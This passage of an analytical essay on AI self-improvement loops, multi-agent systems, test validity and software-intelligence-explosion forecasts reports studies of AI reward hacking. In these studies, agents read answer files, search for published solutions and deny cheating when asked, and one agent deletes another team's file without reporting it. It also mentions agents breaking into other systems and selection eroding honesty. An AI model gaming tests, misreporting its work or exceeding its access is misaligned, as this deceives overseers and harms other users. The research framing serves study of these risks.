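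Much of the advantage would come from the emulations' willingness to be deleted. Operators could save an emulation when it was rested and focused, make a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might raise productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Operators could also teach thousands of copies by different methods and use the best performers as templates for the next generation.

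Copies would also be easier to trust. Operators could test one saved version exhaustively, and every copy would start with the same loyalties. Experience might change a copy's loyalties, but operators could replace the copy before those loyalties changed much.

Some people might accept these terms. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Someone who holds this view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting a day. In a market where wages barely covered the cost of hardware, even a modest productivity advantage would let such groups displace other emulations.

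Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that maintaining shared values in a large group takes a lot of effort. Successful organisms and teams are closely integrated, but species and nations are much less so. As the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may diverge, and detecting this could also take a lot of effort. Even members with identical values can coordinate badly.

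Hanson also thought that contracts, property rights and trade could provide most of the gains. A copy could agree, before its creation, to end its life when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Such an agreement requires much less loyalty than a superorganism does.

His most relevant objection for a breeding loop is that constantly returning to one saved version would reduce innovation. Copies that had adapted to different jobs might be impossible to merge, and the version with the best average performance might be much worse at each job than a specialist. Abrantes and colleagues saw this pattern in merged language models, where their best all-rounder was far worse at maths than the maths specialist. Distillation is a partial answer, because it could preserve a copy's useful solutions before the copy is deleted.

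Hanson accepted that copies of one highly trained worker would coordinate somewhat better than strangers. Sotala adds that they would misunderstand one another less, since they would share concepts. But minds this similar are also likely to make the same mistakes.

### Ten agents and their shared errors

Suppose ten agents each solve 30% of a set of problems, and a verifier can recognise a correct solution. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten fail on a problem is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the group solves about 97%. If they all fail on the same problems, the group still solves only 30%.

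Real groups fall somewhere in between. If half the problems are impossible for every agent and each agent independently solves 60% of the others, the group solves almost exactly 50%, and adding more agents won't help.

The group also needs the verifier. On yes-or-no questions, ten independent agents that are each right 30% of the time produce a correct majority only about 10% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. Voting is less accurate than a single agent here because most of the agents are usually wrong.

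Models from different companies share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, versus the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even across companies.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the three models are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts removes only about 15% of the variance in their errors. With a correlation of 0.2, averaging would remove 53%.

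A group's votes can therefore be worth much less than their number suggests. If n voters have an average error correlation of r, they carry about as much information as this many independent voters:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language-model judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would give only 2.6 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

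A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, though some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which made the error look like a consensus.

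Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives an exact limit for any method that picks one member's answer, including voting and routing:

accuracy ≤ 1 − share of questions that every model gets wrong

Correlations between pairs of models do not determine this share. Suppose models A, B and C each miss two of four questions. If A misses questions 1 and 2, B misses 1 and 3, and C misses 1 and 4, no method of choosing among their answers can get question 1 right. If C misses 2 and 3 instead, every question is answered correctly by at least one model. Each pair shares exactly one error in both cases, so the correlations are the same.

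Chen tested 67 models on 330 competition maths problems, and all of them failed on the same 17. That is more than twice as many shared failures as pairwise correlations had predicted. A system that chooses among these models' separate answers could therefore solve at most about 95% of the problems. This limit does not apply to agents that build on one another's work, because together they may produce an answer that none would have given alone.

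### Teams and single agents at equal cost

A team that outperforms one agent may simply have used more computing power. To separate the two effects, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team:

- independent agents, whose results a program joins without checking them;
- agents under an orchestrator, which assigns the work and checks the results;
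- agents that debate as equals;
- agents with an orchestrator that can also talk to one another.

The researchers gave every system the same tools and instructions, and matched the total number of reasoning steps. They tested 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

| Tasks | Single agent's score | Change with a team, depending on its type |
|---|---|---|
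| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The average change was −0.3%, so teams had no general advantage. They did best in financial analysis because the work divides naturally. One agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third assessed the effects on operations. A single agent had to do these jobs one at a time and covered each less thoroughly.

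Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a short sequence of steps, each of which depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. The messages between agents used up steps that they needed for the task.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less left to gain. This is only a rough guide, since debating agents still raised results on the office work from 62.9% to 66.4%. The results for software and command-line tasks are uncertain, because each combination had only 20 tasks.

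Because their agents had to coordinate, teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to match its performance. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) explains part of this disadvantage with a theorem from information theory. If an agent writes a message using only what it has read, the message cannot contain more information about the correct answer than the original material did, and a summary usually contains less. A single agent that sees all the material and uses it perfectly is therefore at least as likely to answer correctly as a team that relies on summaries.

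Tran and Kiela compared single agents with teams of agents on questions that require linking several facts, giving each system the same number of tokens for reasoning. With 1,000 tokens, single agents averaged 41.8% and the best type of team averaged 38.8%. With 10,000, the averages were almost equal, at 42.6% and 42.3%. Teams did better only with 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

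Real models make imperfect use of what they read, which gives teams a chance to outperform a single agent. When the researchers replaced 70% of the text with random words, a team that worked step by step clearly beat the single agent. Adding irrelevant sentences was not enough to reverse the result.

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* that teams had an advantage even with intact text. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 exam questions and allowed each method up to about 20 times the computation of a single answer. A single answer was right 64.3% of the time. Voting over the model's separate answers reached 68.7%, debate 70.0%, and a mixture of agents 71.4%. In a mixture of agents, several copies of the model propose answers, other copies read and improve them, and a last copy writes the final answer.

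The two studies gave single agents different ways to use extra computation. Tran and Kiela's agents could reason for longer in one continuous chain, while Wunderlich and colleagues' model mostly made separate attempts. When that model repeatedly tried to correct its own answer, it did worse than with one attempt. A team may therefore help most when a model cannot make good use of extra computation by itself.

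*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models when a team of agents outperforms a single agent with the same total computing budget. It assumes that an agent's edge over guessing grows as a power, β, of its budget. If n agents share the budget equally, each one's edge falls by a factor of n^β, but combining n independent votes strengthens a weak signal by a factor of √n. The team therefore does better if β is below 0.5, meaning that quadrupling one agent's computation would less than double its edge. Shared errors reduce the team's gain because the effective number of independent votes, which is smaller than n, replaces n in the square root.

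Sharing progress can work better than voting. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes agents that write programs and proofs that the programs work, dividing each task into subgoals and sharing their results. With GPT-5, giving one team more computation was better than starting a second, separate team until the budget reached about 1,200 model calls. For agents that worked through the task in sequence, starting a second attempt was better after only about 22 calls.

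## Whether the test can tell which system is better

A team of agents needs a way to recognise a right answer, and a breeding loop needs a way to recognise a better system. The second premise of the argument is that a test can do this. Tests can fail in three ways:

- With noise, a system scores well because it was lucky.
- At a ceiling, good systems and better ones all score close to the maximum.
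- With gaming, a system scores well without having the ability that the developers wanted to measure.

### Noise

Suppose 1,000 candidates solve 60% of problems on average, with a standard deviation of two percentage points in true ability, and a developer tests each on 100 randomly chosen problems. Luck alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 4.9 points, and differences in ability raise it to 5.3. The top score will be about 60 + 3.24 × 5.3, or 77%. By the earlier formula, r × i × σ, the winner's true ability is only about 2.4 points above the average, or 62.4%.

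On 100 new problems, the winner would lose about 15 points of its 17-point lead. A developer who believed the first score would overestimate the progress sevenfold.

Testing every candidate on 2,500 problems would select a better winner, with a score of about 67.2% and a true ability of 65.8%, but it would take 25 times as much testing. Retesting only the top few candidates on new problems would take less testing.

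### Ceilings

Suppose one agent solves 99% of problems and another solves 99.9%. The second makes a tenth as many mistakes, but on a test of 100 problems they will tie with full marks about a third of the time. Using harder problems would separate them better than adding more problems of the same kind.

Researchers at the University of Cambridge ran a self-improving agent for a long time with a fixed evaluator, the program that scores the candidates. Eventually every candidate looked about equally good, and progress stalled. Team member Alex Iacob describes the limit set by such a test as "a ceiling the agent cannot climb past" in the university's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026).

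Developers can write a harder test, but they must then decide what it should measure. The Cambridge team notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 models and Anthropic's Claude models are nearly tied on the standard coding benchmarks. GPT-5.5 does better on DeepSWE, a harder benchmark with tasks that models cannot have memorised. On FrontierCode, which checks both whether the code works and whether a project could accept it, Claude does better. A loop that used DeepSWE could therefore keep different agents from one that used FrontierCode.

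### Why stronger selection makes gaming worse

Suppose again that honest candidates solve 60% of problems on average, with a standard deviation of two points, and that the test has no noise. One candidate in 100 gets full marks by cheating. Without cheating, these candidates would solve only 55% of the problems.

| Candidates | Chance that the winner is a cheat | Winner's average true ability |
|---|---|---|
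| 10 | 10% | 62.3% |
| 100 | 63% | 58.7% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 55.0% |

A larger group is more likely to include a system that cheats on the test, and that system always wins. With 1,000 candidates, the developer would do better to pick one at random. In the earlier example, where the test is noisy, a larger group still produces a better winner on average.

In a breeding loop, a system that wins by cheating on the test also becomes the parent of the next generation, so later gains may only be improvements in cheating.

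### How often AI agents cheat

AI researchers call this behaviour reward hacking. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* of how often 20 models do it on ordinary tasks. Agents using OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and those using Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

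The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each model attempts every variant five times. Faisal describes one agent whose task was to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

Cheating can distort a benchmark far more than you would expect from these low rates for the best models. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and checked every transcript. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. They cheated by searching the internet for published solutions and reading answer files from the testing system. Cheating raised some models' scores as much as fivefold, so a weaker model could rank first.

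The strictest instructions against cheating, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more after warnings, and cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the testing system.

Developers may also miss much of the cheating. Kouremetis notes that NIST, the US standards agency, found it in only 0.3% of logs from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. That figure covers all logs, not just successful ones, and the models differed, so the rates are not directly comparable. The UK's AI Security Institute describes its counts as lower bounds because the language model that checks its transcripts can miss cases. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five frontier models the institute tested on cyber tasks cheated, and that most would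 not admit it when asked.

One way to improve detection is to plant shortcuts that a program can easily monitor. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) did this for a benchmark of command-line tasks. A breeding loop could disqualify any candidate that uses a planted shortcut, although a candidate might still use one that nobody planted.

Disqualification may not be enough if later agents can see what the cheat did. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied 20,111 agents that could read their teammates' submissions. About a third cheated in the first round, before there was anything to read. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw.

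In many breeding loops, the agent that writes new versions can see the code and logs of earlier ones. Developers may therefore need to remove cheats from the archive rather than just give them a low score, because later agents could copy any that remain.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

The Cambridge team's answer to fixed tests is to improve the evaluator along with the agents. Its name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because their rivals do. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, describe a loop that works as follows:

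1. Freeze the current evaluator, so that every agent faces the same standard until the next checkpoint.
2. Create new versions of the agents and evaluators together, choosing parents by the success of their descendants, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does.
3. At the checkpoint, test the current evaluator and its challengers on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers.
4. Replace the evaluator only if a challenger has a higher cautious estimate of accuracy.
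5. After a replacement, erase every score the old evaluator gave.

To guard against noise, the cautious estimate is the fifth percentile of the accuracies plausible given the results so far. An evaluator that gets five out of five examples right has an estimate of 61%, while one that gets 45 out of 50 right has an estimate of 80%. The second ranks higher despite its mistakes because there is much more evidence for its accuracy.

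Checkpoints come after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on evaluations, so replacements become rarer and the amount of rescoring stays manageable. Erasing old scores was essential, because when the researchers kept them, a new evaluator barely changed which agents the search favoured.

The table compares the best agents with those from a similar search whose evaluator never changed. On the coding tasks, both searches used ordinary software tests, and the Red Queen system added an AI reviewer that read the code.

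| Task | Fixed evaluator | Evolving evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, 28 new coding tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot, 166 new coding tasks | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Scientific papers, average acceptance by four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Olympiad proofs, average mark out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The coding gains are small, at two extra tasks on DeepSWE and three on Polyglot, and could be luck. The proof writer did no better than its rival with a similar amount of search, and it scored higher after about four times as much. One of the three graders had evolved alongside it. Without that grader, its score was 4.03, slightly below the 4.08 of a system designed by people.

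The result for scientific papers is the largest and the hardest to interpret. One of the four reviewers came from the same search, but leaving it out still gives a rise from about 26% to 44%. No human reviewer read the papers, so the writer may have learned to write better papers, or papers that appeal more to AI reviewers.

A separate experiment shows the risk of using a fixed evaluator. With the reviewer frozen, the writer improved until the reviewer accepted all 75 of its papers. The reviewer's decisions could then guide no further improvement. They were also weak evidence that the papers were good, because the reviewer was only 78% accurate on papers written by people.

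AI reviewers also tended to favour AI writing. The reviewer from the fixed search accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human ones. Iacob and colleagues countered this by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of both AI and human papers, but its accuracy on human papers was 80%, compared with 88% for the fixed search's reviewer. The method treats the earlier acceptances as mistakes, although no one checked whether those papers were good.

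### What keeps the evaluator honest

The anchor prevents the agents and evaluators from drifting towards a standard that suits them both. It consists of human decisions to accept or reject for papers, marks from human graders for proofs, and patches with known outcomes for code reviews.

But the anchor also limits how good an evaluator can become. If an AI reviewer rejected a paper for a flaw that the human reviewers had missed, its correct rejection would be scored as an error under the anchor. The Cambridge team acknowledges this limit and suggests adding other goals and keeping the anchor only as a safeguard. The team's first example is the reviewer that is stricter with AI papers. Each added goal needs its own justification, though, because the anchor cannot show whether that goal is good.

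### Traits that nobody tests

Even an accurate test of ability can change other traits. Animal breeders call this a correlated response. The fast-growing chickens with weak hearts are an example. If two traits have a stable linear relationship, the size of the effect is

shift in the untested trait = correlation × gain in the tested trait

with both changes in standard deviations. In the earlier example, five generations of selection raised ability by 5.4 standard deviations. If ability and honesty had a correlation of −0.2 among the candidates, honesty would fall by 1.08 standard deviations. The average descendant would then be less honest than about 86% of the original candidates, although no one had selected against honesty. With no correlation, honesty would only drift at random, as compassion might in emulations.

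The effect is larger if candidates can game the test, because dishonesty then raises the score directly. The effect depends on the correlation between honesty and the score, which can be strongly negative even if honest candidates are just as able as dishonest ones.

Some evidence suggests that cheating is part of a broader tendency. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Neither study selected among variants, so neither measures the correlation that would arise in a breeding loop.

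The link between ability and cheating isn't fixed either. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models and had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison. Developers could also select for honesty directly, and this need not lower ability much. If honesty and ability are unrelated, discarding the less honest half of 1,000 candidates leaves 500, and the best of these is 3.04 standard deviations above average in ability, compared with 3.24 for the full group. But honesty is hard to measure, since a candidate that games the ability test may game the honesty test as well.

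### The case for slow tests in the real world

Some abilities may have no good test inside a data centre. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that, for this reason, automating AI research will not quickly produce superintelligence in other fields. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Reed starts from the claim that AI systems become good at what they can practise. Programming is unusual because the internet contains the work itself, as code. For most jobs it contains only descriptions and advice, and reading about a negotiation is poor practice for conducting one. Learning more from each example does not help if there are no relevant examples.

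Simulations might supply the missing practice, but Reed doubts it for two reasons. First, AI researchers could not tell whether a simulation was realistic without access to the real task. Second, some information, such as how customers will respond to a new product, does not exist until people act.

An isolated loop would then keep improving its benchmark scores while its real-world usefulness lagged behind. Reed points out that project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. If this is true of programming, where tests are unusually good, the gap could be much larger in management or diplomacy.

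### The reply from learning methods

The research organisation Forethought accepts that missing data will slow progress but doubts that it will stop progress from accelerating. It argues mainly that learning methods transfer between subjects much better than trained networks do. The AlphaZero training method can master both chess and Go, for example, although a network trained on chess cannot play Go. An AI research project could therefore develop a method that learns from few examples, then use it to train AI systems to do real jobs.

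Reed anticipates this reply and objects that researchers cannot compare learning methods without a realistic range of problems. Forethought suggests developing a method on some digital tasks and testing it on very different ones, such as accounting software or an online game. Researchers would keep the methods that transferred best and check them on a few real jobs.

This is a reasonable test of a learning method, and Iacob and colleagues have a small example of something similar. Their system wrote training goals for a simulated robot learning to walk. When they added obstacles during the search, all five runs produced goals that could also be used to train the robot to jump, compared with three of five without obstacles. But both tasks were simulated. A good learning method would still have to learn each real job from real results, some of which take months to arrive.

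Forethought thinks the data could arrive quickly if organisations cooperated. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, an AI could learn from more than 300 years of experience. Forethought expects AI to learn most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace without more hardware. AI could learn existing practice well from recordings, but they would be less useful for choosing between two strategies that no one had tried.

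Forethought also expects AI research itself to become harder. Today's models learned about current methods from millions of human-written explanations, which won't exist for methods that AIs invent. High-quality human examples will also run out once AI surpasses the experts who write them. Forethought argues that these problems lengthen every step by a similar proportion. If two successive steps would have taken four months and one month, they might instead take six months and six weeks, so the second would still be much faster.

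That conclusion holds only if the delay shrinks along with the step. If every step had to wait three months for results from the outside world, the same two steps would take seven months and four months, and no later step could take less than three. Acceleration can therefore continue even if research gets harder, but it can't continue indefinitely if every generation needs a test of fixed length.

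### Which research skills have good tests

Proof checking has no such delay. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, usually far faster than a person could. An agent can't pass by writing persuasively, though people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Proofs in ordinary language are much harder to mark. In one of Iacob and colleagues' experiments, the best evolved grader gave exactly the same mark as human graders only 67% of the time.

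AI research needs skills of both kinds.

| Skill | Available test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proving mathematical results | Proof checker | The formal statement may be wrong |
| Making code faster | Compare outputs and running time | Rare errors may escape notice |
| Fixing software | Automated tests | Agents can game them, and bad code can pass |
| Improving small training runs | Error on new data | The gain may vanish in larger models |
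| Choosing research projects | Results of the projects | May take months or years |
| Making models honest | Behaviour in tests | Models may behave differently elsewhere |

Forethought notes that much less data exists on research taste, the ability to choose promising projects, than on programming. It expects that people will at first keep doing the parts of research that have little data, even when AIs alone could make as much overall progress as people alone.

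A breeding loop could therefore select strongly for programming and mathematics, while research taste and honesty changed mainly through their correlation with those skills. Systems that program better might also choose better projects, but the loop would have no quick way to test this.

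## Whether any of these routes would give a fast takeoff

A loop that could select only for programming and mathematics might still speed up AI research, because both skills help build better AI systems. Whether this leads to a fast takeoff depends on how much sooner each improvement brings the next one.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expresses the problem as an equation:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

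Optimization power is the skilled effort spent improving a system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so it rises as the easy improvements run out. People supply most of the effort at first, but a capable enough system could take over most of it. If the system's effort is proportional to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling takes less time than the last. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and intelligence rises by the same amount every year.

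The equation is close to a definition, so few people dispute it. They disagree about how recalcitrance changes as systems improve.

### Why selection alone gives steady gains

For a breeding loop, the breeder's equation gives the rate of improvement:

gain per year = correlation × selection intensity × variation / cycle time

With ten candidates and a correlation of 0.7, each generation gains 1.08 standard deviations. If a generation takes a month and the variation stays constant, the loop gains about 13 standard deviations every year. If each generation instead multiplies ability by 1.1, ability keeps doubling every 7.3 generations. The gains could be large in either case, but they don't accelerate.

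Gains accelerate only if something in the formula improves as the systems become more capable. Better tests can help only up to a limit, because their correlation with what they are meant to measure cannot exceed 1. Raising that correlation from 0.7 to 1 increases the gain by 43%. More candidates help little, since going from ten to a million only about triples the selection intensity. Lasting acceleration therefore has to come from shorter cycles or more useful variation.

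Suppose the first generation takes 30 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Twenty generations then take 264 days instead of 600. If every generation includes a 10-day test that can't be shortened, and only the remaining time shrinks by 10%, they take 376 days.

Systems that propose better changes as they improve would produce more useful variation. Hyperagents reported one step of this, in which experienced agents improved a maths grader more than untrained ones did. Researchers use models of automated AI research to study what would happen if such steps continued.

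### The returns to software research

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models a company whose AI systems do all its research on a fixed stock of hardware. "Software" here includes algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and scaffolds. A doubling of software is an improvement that helps as much as running twice as many copies of the AI.

The central quantity is r, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. This r is unrelated to the correlation r in the selection formula. Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1.

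At r = 1.2, cumulative research effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, for software to double once. Each doubling therefore takes 1.78 times as much new effort as the last. But the improved AI systems do twice as much research per day, so each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before (1.78 / 2 = 0.89).

At r = 0.8, the effort needed grows by a factor of 2.38 while the research workforce doubles, so each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last. Shulman's equation for emulated engineers has the same structure. The emulated workforce doubled at regular intervals when r was 1, and its growth slowed when r was 0.5.

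This calculation assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice, researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work, and they share the same computers for experiments. Forethought represents both effects with a number p, so that doubling the workforce multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p. At its median value of 0.3, doubling the workforce makes progress only 23% faster. The time for each doubling of software then follows this rule:

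next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

| r | Change in doubling time, p = 1 | Change in doubling time, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 183% longer | 37% longer |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 5% longer |
| 1.0 | None | None |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3% shorter |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 14% shorter |

The threshold is still 1, but progress accelerates or slows much more gently. At r = 1.2, software has to double 20 times before the pace of progress doubles, compared with 6 times if p is 1.

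### From software doublings to years of progress

The model starts with a jump in the speed of software progress when AI takes over the research. Forethought assumes that 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace each human researcher. In its simple model, the extra copies make software progress 2.8 times as fast and the extra thinking speed makes it 5.5 times as fast, for a combined speedup of about 15 times. Forethought chose a more cautious median speedup of 8 times, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

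Software progress also has a limit, since no algorithm could make a pocket calculator as capable as a human expert. Forethought estimates that this limit is between 6 and 16 years' worth of progress away at recent rates, where each year multiplies effective compute by about ten. It assumes that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 11 years' worth of progress away, r falls below 1 after about two years' worth. The pace has risen by only about a third by then, so most of the speed-up comes from the initial jump.

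Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to additional computing power. An eightfold speed-up in software alone would therefore bring about four years' worth of AI progress in a year. Allowing for uncertainty in every parameter, Forethought obtains these probabilities:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
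| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

Three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, so this would be a dramatic change. Forethought also cites an estimate that six years' worth of progress could take a company from 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top expert, to 30 million superintelligent ones that think four times as fast.

A takeoff of this kind would usually be moderate in Bostrom's terms. At four times the recent pace, a week brings about a month's worth of progress. Getting six years' worth in a week would require progress more than 300 times as fast as today's. If every parameter takes its most favourable value at once (an initial speed-up of 32, an r of 3.6, a p of 0.6 and the most distant limit), the model reaches six years' worth in about 11 days, which is close to a fast takeoff.

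The model also assumes that nobody pauses to check or understand the new systems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into other systems. A takeoff interrupted for that long could not finish within days.

### How Forethought estimated r

The median of 1.2 comes from one measurement and a series of adjustments.

| Step | Estimate of r |
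|---|---|
| Start with the measured efficiency gains in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Count gains in capability as well as efficiency | 2.8 |
| Add fine-tuning, scaffolds and prompts | 4 |
| Stop the growth of computing power for experiments | 3 |
| Stop giving researchers larger hardware to design for | 1.7 |
| Allow for improvements becoming harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The starting figure is based on good data, but it describes image recognition rather than language models. The adjustments matter more, and several rely on judgement. Forethought doubled r to account for capability because small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying it by about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. Without the doubling, the final estimate would be 0.6 and progress would slow down.

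Forethought also tried counting efficiency alone and got an r of 1 to 2. But that check leaves out the last three adjustments, which together reduced the main estimate by 70%. The same reduction would lower this r to between 0.3 and 0.6.

Forethought gives r a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which implies a probability of about 60% that it exceeds 1. The range is useful mainly because it shows that r could plausibly be above or below 1.

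### Whether computing power would hold research back

Even very intelligent researchers have to run experiments, and experiments need computers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection with a formula that economists use for labour and machinery:

pace of progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here compute and labour are multiples of their present amounts, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the amount of each input limits how much adding the other can raise the pace. If compute stays at 1 while labour grows without limit, the labour term shrinks to zero and the pace can never exceed 2^(1/|ρ|) times the present pace.

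| ρ | Maximum speed of software progress |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | No maximum |

Economists' estimates for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, with one estimate for American manufacturing at about −0.4. If AI research resembled manufacturing, even a trillion superintelligent researchers could make software improve at most six times as fast as it does now.

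Forethought gives several reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck in AI research. Economists typically studied cases where the ratio of labour to machinery changed by about a factor of two, while an explosion would multiply research labour by thousands. They also studied the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster-thinking ones. More efficient algorithms also let the same computers run more experiments.

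Critics answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and fixed hardware can support only a fixed number of those. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world's hardware could support has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of computing power. Progress did not slow as a result. This is good evidence that researchers can learn from relatively small experiments. It is weaker evidence that progress would continue on fixed hardware, because total computing power grew enormously during those ten years.

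Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. At those values, the bottleneck would have little effect until research labour had grown about 100,000-fold. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute would increase 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

### How much past progress came from larger models

Another compute bottleneck affects the finished models rather than the experiments. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, argues that scaling may have caused much of what researchers have measured as software progress.

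Some improvements save more computing power in larger models. One study compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of network. The transformer and later improvements made training 6.3 times as efficient at a budget of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. An extrapolation to 10²³ operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. Most of that gain comes from the switch to transformers and from a better balance between model size and training data.

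If this is typical, developers made software much more efficient by using a few good ideas at ever larger scales. Models of a software intelligence explosion attribute those gains to research effort, so they would overestimate r. On fixed hardware, the gains would stop growing with scale, and AI researchers would need new ideas to replace those gains.

The study extrapolates from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also thinks better training data explains much of the progress. Developers now filter data carefully and generate examples to teach particular skills. In one early case, a small model trained on a larger model's outputs kept 97% of the larger model's ability at 3% of its training cost. AI researchers could continue this work on fixed hardware, although copying a larger model's abilities doesn't by itself produce a more capable one.

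The value of r may also be higher than older studies suggest. Some estimates assume that software becomes three times as efficient each year, but Epoch AI's best guess is ten times, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. A threefold gain is 1.6 doublings and a tenfold gain is 3.3, so using Epoch AI's figure alone would roughly double r.

The Epoch AI author leans towards the view that bottlenecks are strong, but still gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. Forethought gives 10–40% for a similar event, so the two sides disagree more about the reasons than about the probability.

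### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

AI systems already do a growing share of the research in leading companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the increase could come from choosing more suitable ones.

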